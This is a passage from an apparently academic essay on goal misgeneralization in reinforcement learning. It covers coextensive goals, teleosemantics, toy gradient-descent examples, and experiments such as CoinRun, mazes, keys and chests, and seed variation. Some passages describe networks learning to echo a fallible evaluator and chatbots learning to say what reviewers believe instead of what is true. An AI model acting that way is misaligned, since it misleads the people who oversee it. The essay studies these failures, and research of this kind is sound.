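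The proof uses an agent that always does what is best for the rival goal. In training, the same policies are best for both goals, so this agent also does what is best for the rewarded goal, and the procedure may therefore produce it. Where the goals diverge, the agent still does what is best for the rival goal, and so does very badly by the rewarded one.

The lemma shows only that training may go wrong. It gives no probability of this, and it assumes that the procedure could produce any of the optimal agents. Friedl and colleagues define a closely related condition, indifference between two agents, to mean that the algorithm may output either one "for all the developers know". On this reading, the result concerns what developers can rule out, and it could hold even if the algorithm produced the same agent every time. Someone who knew the starting parameters in the corridor could have predicted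 which network would go for the coin.

### Whether varied training removes the problem

An engineer might reply that the corridor is badly designed training. If the coin had sometimes been in the first cell, the two reward functions would have rewarded different moves. Suppose network A, with *b* = 3 and *w* = 1, is trained on such a level and goes left twice, which would happen in about one of every seventy attempts. The reward for the coin then lowers *b* and raises *w*, and the difference between them falls from 2 to about 1.65. With enough episodes like this, A will learn to go for the coin. The same moves would have received no reward under the function that rewards reaching the end.

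This is a good reply, because a goal stays in the compatible set only if it recommends what the network does in every training situation, so adding situations can remove goals but can't bring any back. But the situations have to vary in the right way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on thousands of CoinRun layouts that all had the coin at the end, and the agent still ran to the end when they moved the coin.

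Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine how far varying the environment can help an observer who watches an agent act optimally and tries to work out its reward function. In their example, the agent always takes a shortest path through a maze to a square called *x*. This could mean that only *x* is rewarding, or that another square, *y*, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this adds no steps. The observer can find out which is true by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent goes to *y* instead if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental, because further experiments can remove it.

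Amin and Singh call an ambiguity representational if no experiment could remove it. For example, subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which lead to the same choices in every environment. They regard these as the same incentives in different units, like a price in dollars or in cents. They also treat a reward function that is the same in every state as a representational ambiguity, since any behaviour is optimal for it. This ambiguity is more substantial, because an agent that is indifferent to everything differs from one that wants coins, even if both make the same moves. Amin and Singh handle it by requiring the observer to identify rewards only for agents that are not indifferent.

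In policy-gradient training, a reward of 10 for the coin instead of 1 makes the first update ten times as large and will usually lead to different final parameters, even though the incentive is the same. Rewarding the agent for reaching the end instead of the coin creates a different incentive but doesn't change training in the original corridor.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer with unlimited control over the environment can estimate an agent's rewards in few experiments. The observer first makes the agent choose between pairs of states. One experiment can test many pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state. The observer finds the least rewarding state the same way. For each remaining state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between that state and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds to find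 the point at which the agent switches. With 1,000 states, it takes about 27 experiments to estimate every reward to within one per cent of the range: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to adjust the odds.

So variation could reduce the set to a single goal, apart from differences in units, if the list of states is fixed and finite, someone can make any action lead from any state to any other, and the agent always acts optimally. Amin and Singh call such control over the environment unrealistic. With a limited range of environments, goals that agree in all of them will remain even after an observer has tried every one. If the list of states doesn't distinguish gold coins from brass ones, no experiment with those states can show which kind the agent is after. And if the list is open-ended, the rat's problem returns, because a network that has met the coin in every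 cell of a five-cell corridor might still ignore coins in corridors of more than a hundred cells.

Training also differs from observation because a rare case that separates two goals may have too little effect on a network, which changes with each batch of episodes. Amin and Singh's agent already has its reward function, so one revealing experiment may be enough to exclude a rival. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about this for training that aims at a high average reward, assuming that training finds some policy whose average is within a certain tolerance of the best possible. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, the tolerance is 0.01, and the coin is away from the end in one level in a thousand. A network that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.001 on average, so training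 may stop with that network.

Their remedy is to train the network against an adversary that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, which is the best policy's reward minus the network's. If the network ignores the coin, the adversary will keep moving the coin away from the end, and the network's regret will be far above the tolerance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within the tolerance of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within the tolerance of the best average reward, for any mixture of the levels available to the adversary. The proof does not cover other levels. It also does not rule out goals that differ from the rewarded one but reduce the reward by no more than the tolerance.

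Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the separating cases. This is easy to ensure for coins, but Friedl and colleagues give an example where it is not. Developers train a network to judge whether computer code is correct, and reward it for agreeing with a human engineer. If the engineer is right about all the code in training, the rewards fit both the goal of judging the code correctly and the goal of predicting what the engineer will say. The separating cases are programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the developers added these programs to the training, the rewards would fit only the second goal, which is not the one they wanted, because the engineer would call the programs correct and the network would be rewarded for agreeing. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that the network can learn to predict,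 then, under certain conditions, every network that performs optimally will give the evaluator's answer even when it has better information.

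## Whether the trainer's intention or the training method picks out one goal

In a corridor where the coin always lies at the right-hand end, the rewards fit the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well. But training differs from natural selection in two ways, either of which might pick out one goal. First, somebody chose the rewards for a purpose, and Fodor allowed that a selector with a purpose can select for one of two coextensive traits. Second, training calculates an adjustment for every parameter of a single network, whereas natural selection removes whole individuals from a population.

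### The trainer as breeder

Fodor's Granny selects her zinnias for their price, not their roots, because she cares about the price. Similarly, a developer who wants an agent that collects coins is training the network to reach the coin, not the end of the corridor, even if the coin is always there. If she had found the coin in the first cell, she would have wanted the network to go left. Her intention makes this counterfactual true, as Fodor's third premise requires, so there is a fact about what she was selecting for.

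But this fact is about the developer, and Granny's purpose does not become the zinnia's. A zinnia has no purposes, so the silver foxes that researchers bred for tameness are a better comparison. A tame fox may want food or company, or it may just be less afraid of people, but it does not want to be tame. The breeders' purpose explains why such foxes exist, but to learn what a fox wants, we have to find out what the breeding did to it.

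A developer who wanted the agent to reach the end of the corridor could run the same training program with the same random numbers and get an identical network. The only difference would be the developer's intention, which, like the two engineers' reward functions, is outside the network.

A developer's intention affects a network only through what she does, such as choosing the levels and the reward and deciding when to stop training. She might train ten networks, move the coin, and keep the one that follows it. If she never moves the coin, her intention makes no difference to which goal the network acquires. Her intention may also be incomplete. If she has never considered whether a brass token counts as a coin, there may be no fact about whether she was selecting for coins alone or for both coins and tokens.

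### Functions from design and from feedback

Some philosophers would still say that the developer's purpose gives the network a function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses Nicholas Shea's account, on which an outcome is a system's task only if the system produces it robustly, in response to different inputs and in varying conditions. The system must also produce it for the right kind of reason, which can be that a designer intended the outcome, that it helped the system's ancestors to reproduce, that it kept the organism itself alive, or that feedback reinforced it.

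Shea includes design because people can build things to do what no feedback would favour, such as a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. But design cannot explain where content comes from in the first place, since it depends on what the designer's own thoughts are about.

Design functions do distinguish between coextensive outcomes. A guided missile that miscalculates its own position and lands a kilometre north of its target every time has still missed. Similarly, a network that runs to the end of the level after someone moves the coin has failed at what the developer built it to do. But a network that follows the coin has the same design function, so we can use the function to judge which network succeeded but not to predict what either will do.

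Feedback can give a system a task without depending on anybody's thoughts. On Shea's account, as Williams explains it, frogs kept snapping because the things they caught were flies, or were nutritious, not because they were small and black. The frog's task is therefore to catch flies or nutritious things, and Shea accepts that nothing may decide between these two. By the same reasoning, if the scoring program checks for the coin, reaching the coin reinforced the network's habit of going right, and reaching the end merely accompanied it. So this account also selects the coin, but again because of what the scoring program checks, which is outside the network.

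Design and feedback can also conflict. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank that uses a network called SmartCredit to rate loan applicants. It gives an applicant named Lucie a score of 550 out of 1,000, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. The programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases and scored it by how closely its ratings matched those of human assessors, but the bank wanted to know who would repay. Suppose the assessors had regularly underrated people like Lucie. Her score is then a mistake by the bank's standard, but it may be exactly right by the standard used to train the network.

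Chatbots raise the same difficulty. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes a language model's proximate function, predicting the next word or piece of a word, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, much as Williams does about the capital of Poland, that training on human feedback can give a model the ultimate function of producing true statements, because reviewers reward truthful answers.

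This is plausible when the reviewers check the facts. But the reward depends on what they believe, as it did for the engineer who judged computer code. The truth affects the reviewer's belief, which in turn affects the reward, so Sober's test counts both as causes of the reward. The feedback therefore supports "say what reviewers believe" as the function at least as well as "say what is true". A defender could reply that the company told its reviewers to reward honesty, but that reply appeals to the company's intention rather than to the feedback.

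### Goals from reward

A thing can have a function without having a goal. A heart, for example, has a function but doesn't want anything. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) distinguishes the two by how a system learned. He argues that the neural network DQN has a goal, while another network, AlexNet, has only a function. AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. After each guess it received the correct label, and its guess had no effect on which image came next. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Its moves changed what it saw next, so it had to learn moves that earned no points immediately but made it possible to score later.

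DQN learned by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward it could expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move, training shifts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that situation. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

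In the five-cell corridor, suppose that every estimate starts at 0, that γ is 0.9 and that each update corrects the whole error. Moving right from the fourth cell earns a reward of 1, so the estimate for that move rises to 1. The next time the network moves right from the third cell, it earns nothing, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the estimate for this move rises to 0.9. The network will now choose to move right from the third cell because of where that leads. According to Butlin, when we explain what a system does in this way, we attribute a goal to the system as a whole.

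The goal Butlin attributes is greater total reward over an episode. Butlin asks which systems have goals at all, and the answer does not decide between the coin and the end, because the calculation contains only R, which is 1 whether the scoring program checks for the coin or for the end. If anything, the account adds a third candidate, since "getting reward" also describes everything the network did in training. Butlin does say that the account is meant as a standard for judging a system's actions, not as a description of what a person has in mind when acting.

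Butlin also considers a network that learns to copy every move of a reward-trained agent by being told the correct move each time. The copy behaves exactly like the original, but on Butlin's account it has no goal, because its training was never sensitive to the moves' consequences. This use of "goal" is reasonable for identifying which systems' actions can succeed or fail. It is of little use for predicting where the agent will go when the coin moves, because the copy and the original will go to the same place.

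Goldstein and Levinstein offer a more general account, in which the function of an arrangement of weights depends on its role in minimizing the loss. This account cannot distinguish between coextensive goals either. The parameters of the two networks in the previous section contributed equally to earning reward in training, but when the coin moved, one network followed it and the other ran to the end. "Lowering the loss" describes whatever training preserves, much as "enhancing fitness" describes whatever natural selection preserves. Shea rejects enhancing fitness as the frog's task because it restates that snapping succeeded without explaining how.

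### A unit with two inputs

Goldstein and Levinstein set aside the difference between random mutation and gradient descent. That difference may not matter to whether a network has functions, but it affects which solution the network reaches among those that fit the training data.

The smallest example is a single unit that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. One input registers the coin with a strength of 1. The other registers the wall at the end of the corridor with a strength of 2, perhaps because the wall fills more of the picture. The coin and the wall always appear together, and the unit's output should then be 1:

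output = (w₁ × 1) + (w₂ × 2)

loss = ½ (output − 1)²

The loss is zero whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) satisfy this by responding only to the coin, and (0, 0.5) by responding only to the wall. The weights (−1, 1) also satisfy it, by responding positively to the wall and negatively to the coin. Suppose that an engineer follows Fodor's picture of natural selection by generating a million units with random weights and discarding all but those whose loss is almost zero. The remaining units will be scattered along the whole line of solutions, and nothing in this procedure favours a coin unit over a wall unit.

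Gradient descent works differently. The slope of the loss for each weight is the error, output − 1, multiplied by that weight's input. The wall's input is twice as strong, so w₂ always moves twice as far as w₁. If both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1, training goes as follows:

| Step | w₁ (coin) | w₂ (wall) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
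| 3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.875 |
| In the limit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

After training, the wall alone produces an output of 0.8 and the coin alone produces 0.2.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought selection could respond only to correlations with success. The coin and the wall correlate equally with success, yet gradient descent gives them different weights. It can do so because each slope is a kind of counterfactual. The slope specifies how the loss would change if one weight were slightly different and everything else stayed the same, so a mindless process can use counterfactuals.

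These counterfactuals concern different weights in the same situation, but Fodor asked how the same creature would fare in a different situation, such as one where the coin and the wall were apart. The calculation doesn't include the loss in that situation.

The method therefore breaks the tie in the wall's favour, but only because the wall's input is a larger number, which has nothing to do with which goal is right. If an engineer rescaled the inputs so that the coin had a strength of 2 and the wall a strength of 1, the weights would end at (0.4, 0.2) and the coin alone would produce 0.8. The developer's wishes and the behaviour that training rewards would stay the same.

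The result is also a mixture, a possibility that philosophers tend not to consider when they ask whether the frog is after flies or small dark things. The unit is neither a coin detector nor a wall detector. It is not a "coin or wall" detector either, since such a detector would respond fully to each of them alone. Suppose an agent moves towards whatever produces the larger output. With the coin on its left and the wall on its right, it goes right, and an observer might conclude that it pursues only walls. But if the coin were large enough to register with a strength of 5, it would produce an output of 1, and the agent would turn left.

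The example also shows that the reason the unit received feedback can differ from what the feedback strengthened. If the developer set the target at 1 because a coin was there, the coin explains why the unit received that feedback, but the feedback mostly strengthened the unit's response to the wall. Millikan and Neander disagree in a similar way about the frog, with Millikan looking to what made the snap useful and Neander to what the eye responded to.

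### The loss and the whole training process

For the two-input unit, the loss is the same everywhere on the line of solutions, so it cannot determine where on that line training ends. That depends on the complete training process, which includes the architecture (how the network combines its inputs and parameters), the starting weights, the order of the data, the step size and when training stops. Changing any of these may change the result even if the loss function stays the same.

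Training changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁ wherever the weights start, so the final weights depend on the starting ones. If the weights start at (0.5, 0), they end at (0.6, 0.2), and the unit responds more to the coin than to the wall.

The architecture matters too. Suppose that each weight is the square of an adjustable number, and that both numbers start at 0.1. A weight now grows faster the larger it already is, so the wall's early lead builds on itself. If the steps are very small, the weights end near (0.07, 0.47):

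| Training process | w₁ (coin) | w₂ (wall) | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights start at (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weights start at (0.5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Each weight is the square of an adjustable number | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The order of the examples can also affect what the unit learns. Suppose the training data also include the coin without the wall, again with a target of 1. If training presents the coin alone until the unit's output is correct, and then the pair, the weights go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and stay there, because the unit already gives the right output for the pair. If the pair comes first, it takes the weights to (0.2, 0.4). Training on the coin alone then raises w₁ to 1 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because the wall input is zero and so the slope for w₂ is zero. The wall alone still produces 0.8, and the pair now produces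 1.8. Both units were trained on the same examples, including the coin without the wall, but only the first ends with a weight of zero on the wall. Mixing the two kinds of example throughout training would eventually bring either unit to (1, 0).

Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to find some solutions before others that fit the data equally well. Larger networks also have these biases, and researchers have measured them in trained agents.

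Whether the training history determines the goal therefore depends on what the history includes. The situations and rewards alone do not determine the goal. If the history also includes the starting weights, the architecture and every random choice, it determines the final parameters, and so what the network would do in any situation. It may still be unclear whether that behavior amounts to having one goal, as it is for a unit that responds four times as much to the wall as to the coin.

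Defenders of teleosemantics look to what selection or learning preserved because of its effects, so they cannot simply adopt this wider history. When the weights start at (0.5, 0), most of the coin's final weight of 0.6 was there before training began. That initial part works just as well as the part training added, and it makes the unit respond more to the coin than to the wall, but like Swampman's brain, it did not result from past success.

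### Whether learning is selection

All these accounts treat training as something like natural selection, but some philosophers deny that learning is selection. *Learning and Selection* (2008) adopts, with a small change, a definition from David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn. They define selection as repeated cycles in which things copy themselves, the copies vary, and interaction with the environment causes some to leave more copies than others.

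The paper contrasts this with rocks on a beach. Waves grind the soft rocks into sand while the hard ones last, so the beach comes to contain mostly hard rocks. But a rock's hardness isn't for anything, because no rock inherited it from rocks that had survived by being hard. The paper calls this mere sorting. Learning comes closest to selection when a pigeon learns to peck a button for food, because pecks that bring food lead to more pecks. A gardener who tries one theory after another about growing tomatoes may also be learning by selection. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France is not, because they need not have considered any other hypothesis.

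By this standard, ordinary gradient descent is probably not selection. Each updated network resembles the one before it, which helped produce it, so we might call it a descendant. But it doesn't compete with other variants. An engineer who trains a hundred networks and keeps the best is sorting them, as the waves do. There would clearly be selection only if the engineer then made varied copies of the best ones and repeated the procedure.

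Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that networks undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do, because developers make many choices in building them. But this makes the developer the selector, and a network does not automatically have its developer's purpose.

If functions could come only from selection, a network would get none from gradient descent, and nothing it did could count as a malfunction. Butlin follows Shea in rejecting this condition, and Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that learning may be enough by itself. Some restriction is still necessary, because too many things persist because of their effects. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin points out that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can build up complex abilities and make a system produce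 results reliably. This seems a good reason to treat learning differently from waves wearing down a rock on a beach, since the waves do not change the rock according to how well it did something.

*Learning and Selection* mentions another option, from Millikan. A belief may derive its function from the mechanism that produced it, if that mechanism evolved to produce useful beliefs. For a network, the corresponding mechanism is the training program, whose function is to lower whatever loss an engineer gives it. That function is far too general to favour the coin over the wall. We could make it more specific by adding what the engineer wanted, but then the network's function would again come from design.

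The paper also warns that the parts of an object can each have a function without the whole having one. If a blade, a cog and a handle from different machines fell together by accident into something that opened cans, each part would have a function, but the assembled object would not be for opening cans. So even if every weight in a network had the function of lowering the loss, it would not follow that the network had a goal. The analogy is imperfect, because training adjusts all the weights together in response to what the whole network does. But someone who argues that the network has a goal has to appeal to this joint adjustment, and not just to the functions of the weights.

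If learning is not selection, Fodor's conclusion about selection does not automatically apply to it. But the problem remains, because the arguments about the corridor and the two-input unit depend only on how training calculates its updates, not on whether training counts as selection. In both cases, no update depended on what would happen if the coin were somewhere else.

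## Experiments that separate goals which coincided in training

Each of the corridor networks had only two parameters, so we could work out from them what the network would do. Nobody can do that by hand for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers put the trained network in a separating case and observe what it does.

### The coin, the corner and the keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind on agents that learn from reward. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and tries to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end.

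When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent was still good at getting through levels, but it usually ran past the coin to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the rewarded goal. If it had got stuck or died, they would have called that a failure of capability.

The CoinRun agent may not have been completely indifferent to the coin. An agent that cannot see the coin will still bump into it sometimes, but the CoinRun agent missed it less often than such an agent would. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and many more levels. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it reached moved coins only by accident.

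Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Every maze had different walls, so the agent could not have been repeating a memorized route. In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow line that could be anywhere in the maze. When then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there.

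They also trained an agent to open chests with keys. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent had a use for every key it found. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Keys and chests resemble the links in the frog's causal chain, because collecting keys helped cause the reward and did not merely accompany it.

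Another possible goal is getting reward. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that does not seem to have had this goal. It had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it could learn in training by following an expert partner. It could also see how much reward it had just received. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost reward at one sphere after another. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. An agent competently pursuing reward would have stopped following its partner.

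### The wall that the agent ran through

"Running to the end" can describe more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, or just moving right. They could test this because the agent's network had two outputs, an actor that selects the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor.

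The experimenters first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it got there. If the actor had been pursuing whatever the critic rated most highly, the agent would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it.

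This is good evidence that the actor was not aiming for the wall. It also shows that a single training history can produce different responses in two parts of one network. The actor and the critic learned together from the same levels and rewards, and neither ended up tracking the coin. To say what the agent's goal is, we therefore have to decide which part counts. The actor is the obvious choice for predicting where the agent will go.

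### How often the goals must come apart

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2 per cent of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and doing so in more levels strengthened the effect. This is surprising, because an agent that ignored the coin would have lost very little reward. Even if it had missed every moved coin, it would still have collected 10 in the other 98 per cent of levels, for an average of 9.8.

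In the two-parameter corridor network, only levels that separated the two goals could change the balance between the parameters, which suggests why such a small loss can matter. In CoinRun, 2 per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels in which going for the coin earned more than running to the end, and the other levels did little to favour either behaviour.

But 2 per cent is not always enough. Besides proving that training may neglect rare separating levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, using mixtures in which between one level in 100,000 and one in ten was a separating case. With ordinary training, which picks levels at random from the mixture, the agents needed quite different shares of separating levels to learn the rewarded goal:

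| Task | Rewarded goal | Rival goal | Separating levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

They compared this with training against an adversary that selects levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. One adversary saved and reused these levels. Another also made small random changes to them to produce more like them. When the cheese was usually in the corner, training with either adversary taught the agent to go for the cheese even though only 1 per cent of levels were separating cases. When the experimenters gave the second adversary the best possible score for each level, training with it worked well in all three tasks, even with only one separating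 case in 100,000 levels.

Outside such experiments, the best possible score is usually unknown, so the adversary has to estimate it, for example from the highest score the agent has ever achieved on that level. In the keys and chests environment, separating levels had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score there by luck, and the adversary underestimated how much reward the agent was missing. As a result, the more sophisticated adversary did worse than ordinary training. An adversary also cannot repeat a separating level that never occurs, although one version could create such levels by making larger changes. The method is promising when separating levels are rare, but much less helpful when the training environment cannot produce them.

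Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents from the first task in a single maze, with the cheese in 122 positions. Agents trained with more separating levels or a better adversary found the cheese in more of the positions, but some agents found it in only some of them. Neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" describes such an agent well.

Shah and colleagues give another example, in which an agent gains reward by collecting apples and loses it when monsters catch it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn nothing. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it still collected some apples. Agents trained on 100-step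 episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If runs with different seeds always generalized alike, the rewards, architecture and training method might together be enough to determine the goal; otherwise, chance also plays a part.

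An early test of this used language rather than games. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of the model. On new sentences like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

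McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first sentence does not imply the second, but a network that relies on shared words will judge that it does. Accuracy on these pairs averaged 19 per cent and ranged from 0 to 66. The copies had therefore learned different ways of judging sentences, although their results in training were nearly the same. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies form two groups in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. One group made some use of grammar, and the other treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

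More recent experiments confirm that runs can fall into distinct groups. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as correct or incorrect. Two rules gave the right answer for every training string. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule, because it has two of each bracket but the third has no opening bracket to match. Most networks clearly followed one rule or the other on such strings. Single-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed.

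On the separating strings, some single-layer networks instead answered "correct" whenever the first bracket was an opening one. This rule does not fit the training data, since it gives the wrong answer for half of the incorrect strings. These networks scored at least 99 per cent on strings like those in training, so they must have used a different method there. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the crude rule early and later learned to suppress it, but only for familiar kinds of string. In a new situation, then, a network may follow a rule that would have failed in training, so its goal may not be among those that fit its training history.

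Averages can hide such groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs on an addition task split into successes and failures when the numbers were longer than those in training, so hardly any runs scored near the average.

Seeds also affect the choice between colour and shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the yellow-line maze. They found that shrinking the agent's picture in the original test had made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and trained 100 agents with different seeds, and therefore different training mazes. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

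When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green instead of red, however, many agents went to the line. The researchers attribute this to how the agents detect colour, which is a better explanation than a switch from colour to shape. A computer image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is strong in both red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. If it uses the green channel, it can find a green line but not a red one. Against a black background, many agents had no strong preference between a red line and a green line, and the rest were split about evenly.

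The apparent choice between colour and shape was largely a choice between two colour channels, which most people would never have thought of as rival goals. But an agent's preference for green over red accounted for only about 56 per cent of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line, and one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. In a further set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently, so someone who trained only a few agents would probably have missed it.

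### What earlier training leaves behind

Engineers often train a network for one task and then for another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether the first goal survives the second stage. They trained 12 agents to navigate mazes, each to a different coloured shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent again, rewarding them for reaching one of eight objects, which produced 96 more agents. For another 190 agents, the maze also contained an unrewarded object in at least some stages.

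To test the agents, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with new colours and shapes, which gave 276 possible pairs, and ran each pair 100 times. They then gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

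With a lead of 200 points, for example, the agent should choose A about 76 per cent of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, their predictions of which object the agent would choose more often were correct in 89.73 per cent of cases.

This shows that the agents' choices were fairly consistent, even between objects they had never encountered in training. It is weaker evidence that they had goals, because a simple unit that adds its responses to colour and shape, and turns towards whichever object gives the larger total, would also rank objects consistently.

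Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem and the line. The two results are compatible, because the networks and pictures differed and some features are easier to learn than others. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Agents often kept their preference for features of the first goal after the second stage. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent developed a weaker preference for the new one. For instance, an agent that had already learned to reach another red object did not come to value crosses nearly as much when it later trained on a red cross.

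Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises the value of the rewarded object to a fixed level, and features that are easier to learn take a larger share of the increase. The stronger input of the two-input unit gained more weight for the same reason. We can use the numbers that Brown and Young fitted to their data to work out an example. Suppose that all values start at zero, that the fixed level is 1 and that each stage continues until the object reaches that level:

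| Training | Value of red | Value of cross shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 |

After training on the red diamond, red is worth 0.56. The cross shape is worth −0.14, because training on one shape can make another less attractive. A red cross is worth the sum, 0.42, so the second stage has to add only 0.58. About two thirds of this goes to the cross shape, which brings it to 0.25. Both agents now value a red cross equally, but the model predicts that, given a choice between a blue cross and a red ring, the first agent will more often go to the cross and the second to the ring.

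The model's average error in predicting choices was 0.151, where 0 is a perfect prediction, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that left out the first stage of training had an error of 0.204, so the earlier training matters. A version that included both stages but left out their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Order strongly affected some agents but explained little of the overall variation.

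Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so chance may account for some of the differences between individual agents. The patterns across many agents are more reliable. They suggest that the same final stage of rewards can affect agents differently depending on their earlier training, so "what the network was rewarded for" is an incomplete description of a network's history.

### The coin under two theories of content

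Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's signal represents when it snaps at a fly. Millikan says it represents food, which made snapping useful, while Neander says it represents the fly's small, dark appearance, which triggers the snap. The CoinRun agent raises the same question, with the advantage that the experimenters know exactly what they rewarded.

If training can supply functions at all, Millikan's theory implies that the network's internal state as it nears the end is about the coin. Running to the end earned reward in training only because a coin was there, just as snapping fed the frog only because there was something to eat. On this view, an agent that reaches a bare wall has made a mistake, like a frog that swallows a pellet.

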